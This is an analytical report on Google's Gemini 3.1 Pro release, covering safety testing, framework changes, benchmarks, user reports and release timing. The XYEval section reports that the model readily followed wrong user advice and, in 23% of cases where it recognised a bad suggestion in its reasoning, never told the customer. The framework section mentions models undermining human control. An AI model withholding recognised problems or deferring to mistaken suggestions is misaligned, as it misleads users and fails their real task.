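The card also covers ordinary content rules, which Google tests separately from severe risks. Compared with Gemini 3 Pro, the automated scores barely moved:

| Automated test | Change from Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|
| Safety of text answers | +0.10% |
| Safety in several languages | +0.11% |
| Safety of answers about images | −0.33% |
| Tone of refusals | +0.02% |
| Unjustified refusals | −0.08% |

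Google DeepMind describes these results both as an improvement in safety and tone and as consistent with the earlier assessment. The second description fits better, and Mowshowitz also calls the numbers "a wash". Google DeepMind reviewed the flagged answers by hand and found the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. Specialist teams that attacked the model manually also found it about as safe as Gemini 3 Pro.

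### What the short summaries leave out

The model card has about a paragraph on each area of severe risk. It shows which areas Google tested, whether it used Deep Think, what it concluded, and where abilities had grown since November. But it does not give enough detail for an outsider to check the conclusions.

The Gemini 3.1 Pro model card gives less detail about safety testing than the Gemini 3 Pro report. The earlier report explained how Google DeepMind modelled each threat, described expert attempts to extract dangerous information, and included outside testers' findings. It also discussed early results from a laboratory trial of whether language models help novices with biological work. The card refers readers to that report for details, but the report explains the methods and doesn't include the new model's results. The card mentions no outside testing of the new model and doesn't give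 the number of cyber challenges the model solved.

The missing budgets are a particular problem for Brown's argument. Google DeepMind tested Deep Think at "high levels of inference" but gave no figure. Tests at $50 and $5,000 per task would both fit that description, but they would provide very different evidence about what a well-funded attacker could do.

Mowshowitz thinks the summaries are much better than nothing but set a poor precedent for a frontier model. He also writes that the model reached "several" alert thresholds, but the card lists only one, for cyber.

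### The April 2026 version of the framework

Two months after the dispute, Google DeepMind wrote in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that it tries to use "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" so that its tests cover systems that people are likely to build with a model. This is close to Brown's approach, but the company sets no minimum budget and does not mention modes such as Deep Think.

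The rules for retesting still leave a gap for new modes. Google DeepMind typically checks for a material change in capability after a round of post-training. A new mode that runs an unchanged network involves no further post-training, so it might not prompt a check. Google would then be relying on its original tests to have covered the mode.

The new version also gives Google more discretion over updated models. Google now does another full assessment only if an updated model performs materially better and Google believes the gain could undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The November report mentioned only the first condition. Google DeepMind also treats versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro, so it would probably count as a later version of that model and would not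 automatically get a full assessment.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework adds "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers stealth and situational awareness, and applies when Google can't rule out that a model could significantly undermine human control. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, welcomes the earlier warning but finds this definition vague. It also points out that Google does not specify who can block a release or when outside experts must be involved.

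The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI as a group. It credits them with publishing fuller frameworks but concludes that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

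## Outside tests and user reports

Independent testers also found Gemini 3.1 Pro better than Gemini 3 Pro. It scored higher while producing about as much text, which suggests the improvement came from a better network rather than longer reasoning. But the gains were uneven, and some users saw little change. The new model also still trailed its rivals on some long office and programming tasks. There is much less outside evidence about the February Deep Think.

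### Higher scores from the same amount of reasoning

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had access to Gemini 3.1 Pro before the launch and published its results that day in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: The new leader in AI*. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of ten tests, on topics such as programming, science and factual knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on six of the ten and first overall. In the table, the rivals' figures come from *Gemini Takes the Lead* and Gemini 3 Pro's score comes from an earlier DeepLearning.AI article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*:

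| Model | Score | Cost of running all ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | $892 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 53 | $2,486 |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high reasoning | 51 | $2,304 |
| GLM-5 | 50 | $547 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48 | About $820 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored nine points higher than Gemini 3 Pro while producing about 57 million tokens across the ten tests, only about 2% more than its predecessor. A reasoning model can often raise its score just by reasoning for longer, but a gain achieved that way should have come with a much larger increase in tokens. The new model must instead have made better use of each token, an ability that comes from training.

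The bill rose by $72, or about 9%, a faster increase than in the token count. An extra million output tokens would cost only $12, so most of the increase probably came from input. In tasks with tools, the software repeatedly resends the record of earlier steps to the model, so a model that takes more steps uses more input. Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore have taken slightly more steps on those tasks, but this change is small compared with the gain in score.

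One of the largest gains was on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, where the score roughly doubled to 18%. The problems are unpublished, so there is less reason than with ARC-AGI-2 to suspect that Google trained the model on similar material.

Another large gain, on AA-Omniscience, came from guessing less. The test consists of factual questions and penalises wrong answers, so a model scores better by declining a question than by getting it wrong. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both answered about 53% of the questions correctly. On the rest, Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong answer 88% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 50%. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 41 per 100 questions to about 24, which accounts for essentially all of the 17-point rise in the test's main score. This is also consistent with the unchanged knowledge cutoff, since post-training can teach a model to decline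 questions without teaching it new facts.

The score of 57 applies only to the version of the index that Artificial Analysis used in February. By August 2026, Artificial Analysis had revised the index, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30 on the new version, just above the median of 28 for comparable models.

### A smaller gain on Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also combines many benchmarks into one index, which shows a smaller gain. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 156 points, compared with 153 for Gemini 3 Pro, 156 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 157 for GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third among the models Epoch was tracking when it came out, whereas Gemini 3 Pro had ranked first at its release. According to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*, the previous gain, from the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, was eight points in a little over five months.

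The two indexes combine different tests, so they can rank different models first, but the new Gemini scored higher than the old one on both. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch measured a rise from 73% to 76%, a slightly smaller gain than Google had reported.

Epoch's individual results also show that the model's performance was uneven. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 74%, compared with 47% for Opus 4.6. But Opus led by 33% to 9% on MirrorCode, a set of very long programming tasks. One task was to rebuild a 16,000-line program for analysing biological data.

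Google was far behind on long programming tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the non-profit METR, defines a model's "time horizon" by how long tasks take a human expert. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. METR estimated Gemini 3 Pro's horizon at 3 hours and 44 minutes. The newsletter Understanding AI gives METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, but that number is very rough. A METR researcher agreed that Opus 4.6 was beyond what the organisation's tasks could measure accurately, in a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post criticising the wide error margins.

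### User votes and office work

Arena is a website where people enter a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. As Epoch AI explains in *Text Arena (Coding)*, Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates how likely one model is to beat another. On the usual scale, a model rated R_A beats one rated R_B with this probability:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

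In early April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was third for text, behind two versions of Claude Opus 4.6, according to MUFG Americas' *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro was fifth. These ranks make the models look further apart than they were. Aigazine's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Jumps 13 Points Above Gemini 3 Pro* gives the new model's lead over the old one, and by the formula a 13-point lead means winning about 52% of direct comparisons. The gap to the leader was smaller still, with ratings of 1493 and 1502 in BestHub's *Which AI Model Reigns Supreme in 2026?*

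A 52% win rate is hard to reconcile with more than doubling the ARC-AGI-2 score, unless most Arena requests are easy enough for both models to answer well, in which case voters would mostly be choosing by style. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro placed only seventh on coding requests, though Aigazine reports that it was five places above Gemini 3 Pro in that category.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's weakest result among the ten tests in the Artificial Analysis index was probably on GDPval-AA, in which models carry out realistic office tasks. Its rating of 1316 was lower than those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Sonnet 4.6 was more than 300 points ahead, which by the same formula would mean winning about 86% of direct comparisons. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated over 100 points higher than its predecessor, enough to win about 64% of comparisons between the two.

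Another test of office work, APEX-Agents, ranked the models differently. The test, from the data company Mercor, sets long tasks in investment banking, consulting and law. A user in a Hacker News discussion of the launch listed Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 33.2% and Opus 4.6 second with 29.8%, so even the leader failed about two-thirds of the tasks. According to Mercor, whose post Mowshowitz reproduces, the new model completed five tasks that no earlier model had. It led in banking and consulting, but Google's cheaper Gemini 3 Flash was still slightly ahead in law. The GDPval-AA result is therefore not enough to conclude that Gemini 3.1 Pro was bad at professional work in general.

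### What happens when the user gives bad advice

Benchmarks usually give a model clear, correct instructions, but people often add their own theory about what has gone wrong, which may be mistaken. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 20 September 2026) measured how much these mistaken theories matter. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, so this is not an outside test, but the results are unflattering to Google's models.

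The name refers to the "XY problem", in which someone asks for help with an attempted solution, X, instead of the real problem, Y. A driver whose engine rattles might ask how to install a louder stereo, for example. To recreate this, Wu and colleagues took six existing benchmarks and added misleading advice to the tasks. One of them was Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out through a computer's command line. The procedure there had three steps:

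1. A language model received the task, the correct solution and the tests that check the result.
2. It wrote at most two confident sentences of plausible but wrong advice, beginning with "I think". The advice might name the wrong setting or the wrong cause of a fault.
3. The researchers added the advice to the end of the original instructions and gave the task to the model under test.

The computer environment and the checks stayed the same, so every task was still solvable by a model that ignored the advice.

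Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, or from 60 tasks to 32, the largest relative drop in the study's main results. The model failed 30 of the 60 tasks it had solved without the advice and solved two it had failed before. Those two gains show that luck affects which tasks a model solves in a given run, but luck can't plausibly explain a net loss of 28 tasks.

Wu and colleagues also tried adding a warning to the model's standing instructions. A general warning about the XY problem raised the pass rate to 55.1%. A warning that named the exact bad advice and told the model to ignore it raised the rate to 65.2%, almost the original level, so the model could still do the tasks but followed the user's suggestion too readily.

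All five models in the study did worse on Terminal-Bench with bad advice:

| Model | Normal pass rate | With bad advice | Relative drop | Model that wrote the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.4% | 36.0% | 46.7% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68.5% | 44.9% | 34.4% | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.4% | 53.9% | 20.0% | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.5% | 58.0% | 24.2% | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
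| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.9% | 61.7% | 9.1% | Gemini 3.5 Flash |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is hard to compare with the others because, as the last column shows, it faced advice it had written itself. That advice may have been more persuasive in general, or more persuasive to Gemini 3.1 Pro in particular. Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 all faced advice from a single writer, and among them the Gemini model also lost the most. The study did not include Gemini 3 Pro or the versions of Claude and GPT that competed with Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, so it can't show whether this weakness was new or worse than that of rivals at the time.

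Bad advice also lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores outside the command line. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of large software engineering tasks, its score fell from 53.8% to 37.2%. In simulated airline customer service, it fell from 84% to 44% when the simulated customer made bad suggestions, such as that an upgrade to business class would solve everything, even though the researchers had instructed the customer to give way if the model objected. In the customer service tests, the Gemini models usually recognised the problem with the suggestion in their reasoning, but in 23% of the conversations where Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised it, the model never told the customer.

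### What users reported in the first weeks

Mowshowitz's review includes about 20 short reports from users, who most consistently praised the model's single answers. Several admired its animated SVGs, which are pictures it draws by writing code. Dominik Lukes recommended it for complex geometric images to anyone "willing to wait 6 minutes", and found its reasoning exceptional on some one-off tasks. Another user said it quickly solved a problem that Opus 4.6 had struggled with.

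Most complaints were about longer work. Lukes thought the model too headstrong to trust with a large codebase. Aldo Cortesi spent five hours with it in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line programming tool, and reported that it used tools and followed instructions better than before, but still planned and wrote software worse than Claude or OpenAI's Codex. Petr Baudis described empty replies and others that repeated "Done" thousands of times. The user whose problem it had solved quickly also saw it ignore instructions and make bad assumptions, and compared it to "a genius who struggles with office work".

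Users complain that the model ignores instructions, while the study found that it follows bad advice too readily. Both could be true if the model is poor at distinguishing the requirements in a request from the suggestions, but neither the reports nor the study tests this explanation.

Some of the trouble came from the roll-out rather than the model. Eleanor Berger wrote that Google had "messed up the roll-out", and that errors and usage limits had kept most people from doing serious work with the model. Once capacity improved, Berger found it "definitely very smart" and better with tools than earlier Gemini models. Early impressions probably relied too much on quick questions in the app, because long programming sessions often failed before users could learn much from them.

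The most useful reports on whether the underlying model improved are from people who compared it directly with Gemini 3 Pro. A user who runs the same informal tests on each new model noticed a slight overall improvement, including the best transcription of a Scrabble board so far. Another found it no smarter but better with large texts, which fits Google's higher score for finding details in documents of 128,000 tokens. Piotr Zaborszczyk saw no change, but added that the questions might not have been hard enough.

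These people chose to post in public, and Mowshowitz chose which posts to quote and sorted them into positive and negative, so they aren't a representative sample of Gemini's users. Many were programmers who already paid for Claude or Codex and judged Gemini against them. One hadn't properly tried the new model because earlier versions had been disappointing, and Mowshowitz almost never used his Google AI Ultra subscription. People who use Gemini for email or homework hardly appear. The reports are good evidence that particular faults existed, especially when several people describe the same one, but not of how common those faults were.

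### The cases Google published for Deep Think

The best-known reports of people using the February Deep Think come from Google's own announcement. Lisa Carbone, a mathematician at Rutgers University, works on structures that physicists need to connect gravity with quantum mechanics. She used Deep Think to review a highly technical paper, and it found a subtle logical flaw that human peer reviewers had missed. The Wang Lab at Duke University used it to improve a method for growing crystals that might lead to new semiconductor materials. Deep Think designed a recipe for thin films larger than 100 micrometres, a target that had been hard to reach with earlier methods.

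If Google's descriptions are accurate, these cases show that Deep Think has done such things at least once. The mathematics case is especially informative because other experts can confirm a logical flaw. The Duke case is harder to assess because Google did not publish the recipe, the measurements of the films or the number of recipes the laboratory tried.

A successful case also doesn't show how often a system fails. Suppose a system reviews 100 papers, five of which contain a serious flaw. It finds four of those flaws but also reports flaws in 20 sound papers. Only one in six of its warnings would be right, and a reader would have to check them all. The company could still truthfully publish any of the four successes. Google's mathematicians did publish the full count for their agent Aletheia on the Erdős problems, and most of the answers that experts graded were wrong.

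Google also did not report whether another system could have done the same work. Someone would have to give Carbone's paper to Gemini 3.1 Pro without Deep Think, ideally several times, to learn what the mode added, and also to the December version of Deep Think to learn what the new model added.

Carbone's experience was probably not a fluke, because there is other evidence that Deep Think can find errors in papers. Before STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, Google offered authors automated feedback from a tool that ran an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Google Research's *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* reports that the tool found errors in calculation and logic and that authors responded very positively. But if an older version could already do this kind of work, Carbone's experience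 is weak evidence of what changed in February.

### Epoch AI's study of an earlier Deep Think

The most thorough outside study of Deep Think, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, covers the 2025 version, which ran on Gemini 2.5. Google commissioned the study, but Epoch AI kept editorial control. The study reports failures as well as successes, which makes it much more informative than a list of hand-picked cases.

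Epoch entered the problems from its FrontierMath benchmark into the Gemini app by hand. Deep Think solved 29% of the problems in the three easier tiers and 10% in the hardest, both records at the time. It solved five problems in the hardest tier, including one that no other developer's model had solved. Epoch attributed the progress mainly to better knowledge of mathematics and more accurate calculation, and found that Deep Think showed limited creativity. Epoch gave it ten attempts at each of two difficult problems from the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad, and it solved neither.

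Two professional mathematicians also tried Deep Think on their own work. Paata Ivanisvili posed eight research problems and found that it often identified the real obstacle in an argument, but in six of the eight cases it cited papers that did not exist or did not contain the claimed results. Dan Romik asked it to look for errors in his own graduate textbook. Many of the errors it reported were spurious, apparently because it had misread the PDF, but it also caught a real logical error in the commentary on a proof. Google could have published that catch as a success story much like Carbone's, but Epoch's account also includes the false alarms.

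Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so the 2025 scores are not a baseline for the February version. Gemini 3.1 Pro, without Deep Think, scored 27% on the corrected version of the hardest tier. This can't be compared directly with the older Deep Think's 10%, because both the model and the problems had changed.

Nobody appears to have published a similar study of the February Deep Think. Limited access was one obstacle. At ten prompts a day, a tester with one subscription would need 34 days to try each of the 338 problems in the corrected version of FrontierMath once. Only developers whom Google had selected could use the API. Apart from ARC Prize's results, most published scores for the February Deep Think are Google's own.

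## Why Google released version 3.1 after three months

Google probably released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 because the model was ready, Deep Think was apparently already running on it, and rivals had overtaken Gemini 3 Pro. The number 3.1 suited a large improvement to an existing model. VentureBeat expected faster, smaller upgrades to follow, but Google's next flagship came more than seven months later.

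### Google's stated reasons

In its launch post, Google wrote that "your feedback and the pace of progress have driven these rapid improvements" since November. It did not say which improvements came from feedback. Google had already listed the medium thinking level, the most visible new feature for developers, as "coming soon" when Gemini 3 Pro launched, so that feature was not simply a response to users.

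"The pace of progress" is ambiguous too. It could refer to Google's own progress, which would mean Google released the model because it had something better to offer, or to the industry's, which would mean Google was worried about falling behind.

Google also said it released the model as a preview to validate the changes and improve agentic work before general availability. This explains the release stage more than the date, although a preview does let a company release a model before it is ready to promise stable service.

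Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, came closer to explaining the timing in a post that Thurrott's *Google Releases Gemini 3.1 Pro* quotes. He wrote that Google wanted to "bring this underlying leap in intelligence to your everyday applications right away". The "underlying leap" was the improvement Deep Think had shown a week earlier, so Pichai was describing the release as a wider roll-out of something Google already had.

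Google's *Release Notes* (2026) for the Gemini app include a "Why" entry for every change, but the one for Gemini 3.1 Pro is boilerplate. Its first sentence, about making Gemini "the most helpful AI assistant for everyone", also opens the entries for Gemini 3 Pro and three of the cheaper Flash models.

The Deep Think entries are slightly more useful. In both December and February, Google wrote that it was committed to bringing its latest innovations "faster" to Ultra subscribers. That may be why the upgraded Deep Think came out a week before 3.1 Pro. Ultra subscribers were paying partly for early access, and a service limited to ten prompts a day needs far less computing capacity than a model for everyone.

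### How Google had numbered earlier models

The ".1" was new, but the three-month gap was not unusual. As Li, in *Google announces Gemini 3.1 Pro for ‘complex problem-solving’*, points out, the two previous generations each had a ".5" update. Those updates also came quickly:

| First version | Update | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0, 6 December 2023 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 15 February 2024 | 71 |
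| Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental), 5 February 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 | 93 |

The length of the second gap depends on which release one counts from. Google released a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in December 2024, about three and a half months before Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either way, a numbered update after three months was normal for Google.

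Google had also revised models without changing their numbers. It released the first preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and new previews on 6 May and 5 June, which developers told apart by the date in the model's name. Google made the model generally available later in June. The previews came 42 and 30 days apart, so Google was updating its Pro model more often in spring 2025 than in the following winter.

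Keeping the same number for an updated model had a drawback, because software that relied on the old version could start getting different answers even though its developer had changed nothing. In May 2025, Google redirected requests for the March version to the May version, and developers complained on its forum that it had done so silently.

By Gemini 3 Pro, Google had also dropped the date from the preview's name. Developers requested the model as "gemini-3-pro-preview", so a revised version needed either a date or a new number to distinguish it. Google chose a new number, naming the successor "gemini-3.1-pro-preview".

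### Four explanations

The date and the number need separate explanations. Google's statements, the press coverage and the release record suggest four possibilities, most of which address only one of the two:

| Explanation | Why February? | Why "3.1"? |
|---|---|---|
| The model was finished and already running in Deep Think | Yes | No |
| Rivals had just released stronger models | Yes | No |
| The gain was too large for another preview of Gemini 3 Pro, but came from the same base | No | Yes |
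| Google was moving to faster, smaller releases | Yes | Yes |

These explanations are compatible, because a company can finish a model, feel pressure to release it, and then choose a version number based on how much has changed.

### Why February?

Google was almost certainly using a working version of Gemini 3.1 Pro by 19 February, because its product page describes Deep Think as built on that model.

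The app's instructions also fit this. In December, subscribers had to select both the model and the mode. In February, Google told them to select only "Deep Think". This would make sense if the mode now ran on a model that was not yet in the menu, though Google might just have simplified the controls.

Once the model was running in Deep Think, Google had less reason to delay its release. Developers were still paying for Gemini 3 Pro, although Google could offer them a better model at the same price. Google had also promised safety results after the complaints about Deep Think, and publishing a full model card without naming the model would have been awkward.

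Competition may also have influenced which version Google turned into a product and when. Google already had a fairly new base model in January, so having a finished model doesn't fully explain the release date.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was cheaper than Opus, on 17 February. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro two days later.

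Google had a clear reason to respond because Gemini 3 Pro had fallen behind Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on both ARC-AGI-2 and the Artificial Analysis index. Even the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 had reached 58.3% on ARC-AGI-2, according to VentureBeat, nearly twice Gemini 3 Pro's score. Gemini 3.1 Pro put Google back in first place on both.

The rivals' releases can't explain why Google had a better model to offer. Two weeks is very little time to train and test a model, and Google had released the February Deep Think only a week after Opus 4.6 came out. At most, competition led Google to release a nearly finished model days or weeks earlier than it otherwise would have.

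The close dates are also weaker evidence than they look, because these companies release models so often. Suppose that Anthropic and OpenAI together release an average of one important model a month, at random times. Even if Google had ignored its rivals, the chance that its release would have followed one of theirs within two weeks is 1 − e^(−12 × 14/365), or about 37%.

There are some signs that Google was in a hurry. In the launch post, it said "ambitious agentic workflows" still needed work, an area where Anthropic's models were particularly strong. Google released the model as a preview rather than waiting until it had narrowed that gap.

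Google also struggled to meet demand. In replies to Google's developer forum notice, *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, one paying developer reported getting only "unavailable" errors from the new model for days. Another could not reach it at all, although Gemini 3 Pro had worked. This is consistent with Google releasing the model before it had enough capacity, but popular launches often overload servers even after months of preparation.

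Later events suggest that neither a finished model nor competition was enough on its own to prompt a general release. OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but Google did not produce another Pro model in response. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, it initially gave access only to people who defend computer systems against attacks. In February, Google had a usable model and a reason to hurry, and it did not consider the model too dangerous to release widely.

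### Why "3.1" rather than 3.5?

VentureBeat suggested that Google considered the improvement too substantial for another Gemini 3 Pro preview, but used ".1" so that users would expect an evolution of the existing model rather than a radically new one. Google has not explained the number, but this reading fits its disclosures that the gain was large and that the new model was based on Gemini 3 Pro.

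Earlier ".5" versions brought more visible changes for users. Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in up to a million tokens at a time, compared with about 32,000 for Gemini 1.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro made reasoning before answering a standard part of the Pro model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same token limits, price and knowledge cutoff as its predecessor, and the medium thinking level was a fairly small addition. If a ".5" is meant to signal a change in what a model can take in or how it works, 3.1 was the more accurate label.

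Google may also have been saving "3.5" for a later model. It released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, the first day of its annual developer conference, and reportedly promised a Gemini 3.5 Pro there. If Google already had that plan in February, it needed a number between 3 and 3.5. The ".1" would then be an extra step before the usual mid-generation update, not a replacement for it.

Complaints from users also support giving the model a new number, because they show that the two versions behaved differently enough for some people to want a choice. Several people who replied to the migration notice preferred Gemini 3 Pro for fiction, role-play or humour, and one found 3.1 Pro much worse in Japanese. Another liked to use Gemini 3 Pro to set the tone of a story and 3.1 Pro to develop the details. The replies don't show how common these preferences were, since people who are happy with a replacement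 have little reason to post under a notice like this.

Google planned to switch the "latest" label, which developers can use to request the newest version automatically, to Gemini 3.1 Pro on 6 March. It scheduled Gemini 3 Pro's withdrawal from the API and AI Studio for 9 March, 111 days after that model's release and only 18 days after Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

The notice was also unusually short. One developer pointed out that Google promises in its documentation to give at least two weeks' notice before shutting down a preview. Google announced this shutdown on 26 February, 11 days before the deadline. A later reply suggests that the shutdown may have been delayed slightly, but the same user soon added that the model was gone. Nekro Agent's *Model Deprecations & Discontinuations & Redirections*, a third-party list of Gemini models, also gives 9 March as the withdrawal date.

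In practice, Google treated Gemini 3.1 Pro much like one of the dated previews of 2025. The new version replaced the old one within weeks, and developers had to switch. The main difference was that developers could tell from the new version number that they were getting a different model.

Google later used ".1" for models that the "large gain" explanation does not fit. By the end of March, Google was directing users of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite preview to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, according to Nekro Agent. These users of Google's smallest and cheapest tier were moving straight from 2.5 to 3.1, so the ".1" could not have meant an unusually large improvement over an existing Gemini 3 version. A copy of Google's changelog on Tech Dev Notes (2026) also includes a Gemini 3.1 Flash preview for converting text to speech.

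The "3.1" in these models' names seems to refer roughly to the group of models Google was making in early 2026. Google may still have started the new number because the Pro model had improved. But after February, a developer could not tell from the number alone how much a model had improved or what Google had built it from.

### Did Google switch to faster, smaller releases?

The ".1" may not mean that Google has started upgrading its models more often. VentureBeat interpreted it as a shift from occasional full versions to "more frequent incremental upgrades", but in 2025 Google had already issued three previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro in less than two and a half months, without changing the version number.

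The later releases are a better test. For models after Gemini 3.1 Pro, the table gives separate columns to the Flash line and Google's largest models:

| Date | Flagship models | Flash models |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, preview | |
| 17 December 2025 | | Gemini 3 Flash |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, preview | |
| 19 May 2026 | | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| 21 July 2026 | | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
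| By August 2026 | | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| 2 September 2026 | | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon, for cyber defenders only | |
| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, for cyber defenders only | |
| 10 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, generally available | |

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro 93 days after Gemini 3 Pro, but took another 223 days to announce Gemini 4 Argon, which few people could use at first. Gemini 3.5 Pro would have filled that gap. *Gemini 4 Argon is for cyber defenders only* (Tuffin, 2026) cites an Axios report that Gemini 3.5 Pro never came out. On 30 September, Google's official list of current and retired models did not include it.

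Flash models, by contrast, did get smaller and more frequent upgrades. Google released four numbered Flash versions in the 15 weeks between 19 May and 2 September, and three of them were only 0.1 above the version before. VentureBeat was right that Google would issue more small updates, but they came in the cheaper Flash line, not the Pro line that prompted the prediction.

Flash's fast progress may be one reason Google had not released a new Pro model. Gemini 3.7 Flash had matched the February Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, and by the end of September, Google was recommending Gemini 3.8 Flash for new projects. In an online discussion that Tuffin describes, one developer wrote that "Flash is the new Pro", and another considered 3.8 Flash on high thinking better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. A new Pro model that was only slightly better than a much cheaper Flash model would have been hard to sell.

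The developer who started that discussion disagreed. For customers like him, a faster Flash line did not make up for the missing Pro model. He runs millions of cases through Gemini, each with hundreds of thousands of tokens of documents. He found that Flash wrote well and handled long inputs, but he still needed a larger model for complicated rules and work where mistakes had serious consequences. When another commenter suggested having several AI agents check each result, he replied that this suits interactive programming better than his work, because checking millions of long documents repeatedly would be expensive.

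In February, Google may have planned to update the Pro model more often, and then changed its mind or found that Gemini 3.5 Pro was not good enough. The seven-month gap is evidence against a lasting change to more frequent updates, but it can't rule out a plan that failed. There is little evidence of such a plan. CometAPI (2026), a company that sells access to AI models, mentioned in September that Google wanted near-monthly releases after Gemini 4, but a vendor's page is weak evidence of what Google intended, and the remark is not about February.

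Google also did not make ".1" its standard way to number its largest models. For Gemini 4, it began using the names of chemical elements. It announced Carbon four weeks after Argon but kept the number 4 for both, rather than calling the newer model Gemini 4.1. Google then arranged for Carbon to replace Argon, as 3.1 Pro had replaced 3 Pro. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a third-party copy of Google's changelog, all requests for Argon will go to Carbon from 15 December. That will be 76 days after Google announced Argon, an even shorter period than Gemini 3 Pro lasted.

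The faster-release explanation is therefore the weakest of the four for Google's largest models. The other three hold up better partly because they concern a single decision in February, which later releases test less directly. What happened with Flash-Lite weakens the idea that ".1" always stood for a large gain, but not the narrower claim that a large gain led Google to give the Pro model a new number.

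### What happened to Gemini 3.1 Pro

Gemini 3.1 Pro was still a preview on 30 September, 223 days after Google had promised general availability "soon". Tuffin checked Google's list that day and found no shutdown date for the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 84 days to go from its first preview to general availability.

Some companies need a generally available model because their contracts, regulators or internal rules don't allow previews for important work. Before the summer, a developer posted *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro* on Google's forum, asking what would replace Gemini 2.5 Pro in a live product, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was only a preview. In September, the developer with the millions of long documents said he could not use 3.1 Pro for work that had to stay in the United States, because it was not generally available.

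On 2 November, Google announced that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December, according to Releasebot. Google therefore retired its last generally available Pro model without making a Gemini 3 Pro model generally available to replace it.

Seven months should have been more than enough to validate the changes, so Google's stated reason for the preview looks incomplete. Google has not explained the delay. It may have found problems it could not fix, or it may have decided that the work was not worthwhile with Flash improving so quickly and Gemini 4 on the way.

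Google has handled Gemini 4 differently. Google executive Kavukcuoglu announced Carbon on 28 October in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), and *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026) announced its general availability 13 days later. Google made two cheaper models, Hydrogen and Neon, generally available at release, on 12 and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu presented Neon as a lower-cost model for complex coding and analysis in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

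Carbon briefly cost less than Gemini 3.1 Pro for output. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*, reported introductory rates of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which doubled on 1 December. The table compares the new standard rates with those for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ChangeRadar's *Google Gemini* (2026) still listed at their original level in August. The last column gives the cost of 10,000 tokens of input and 20,000 tokens of reasoning and answer:

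| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Example request |
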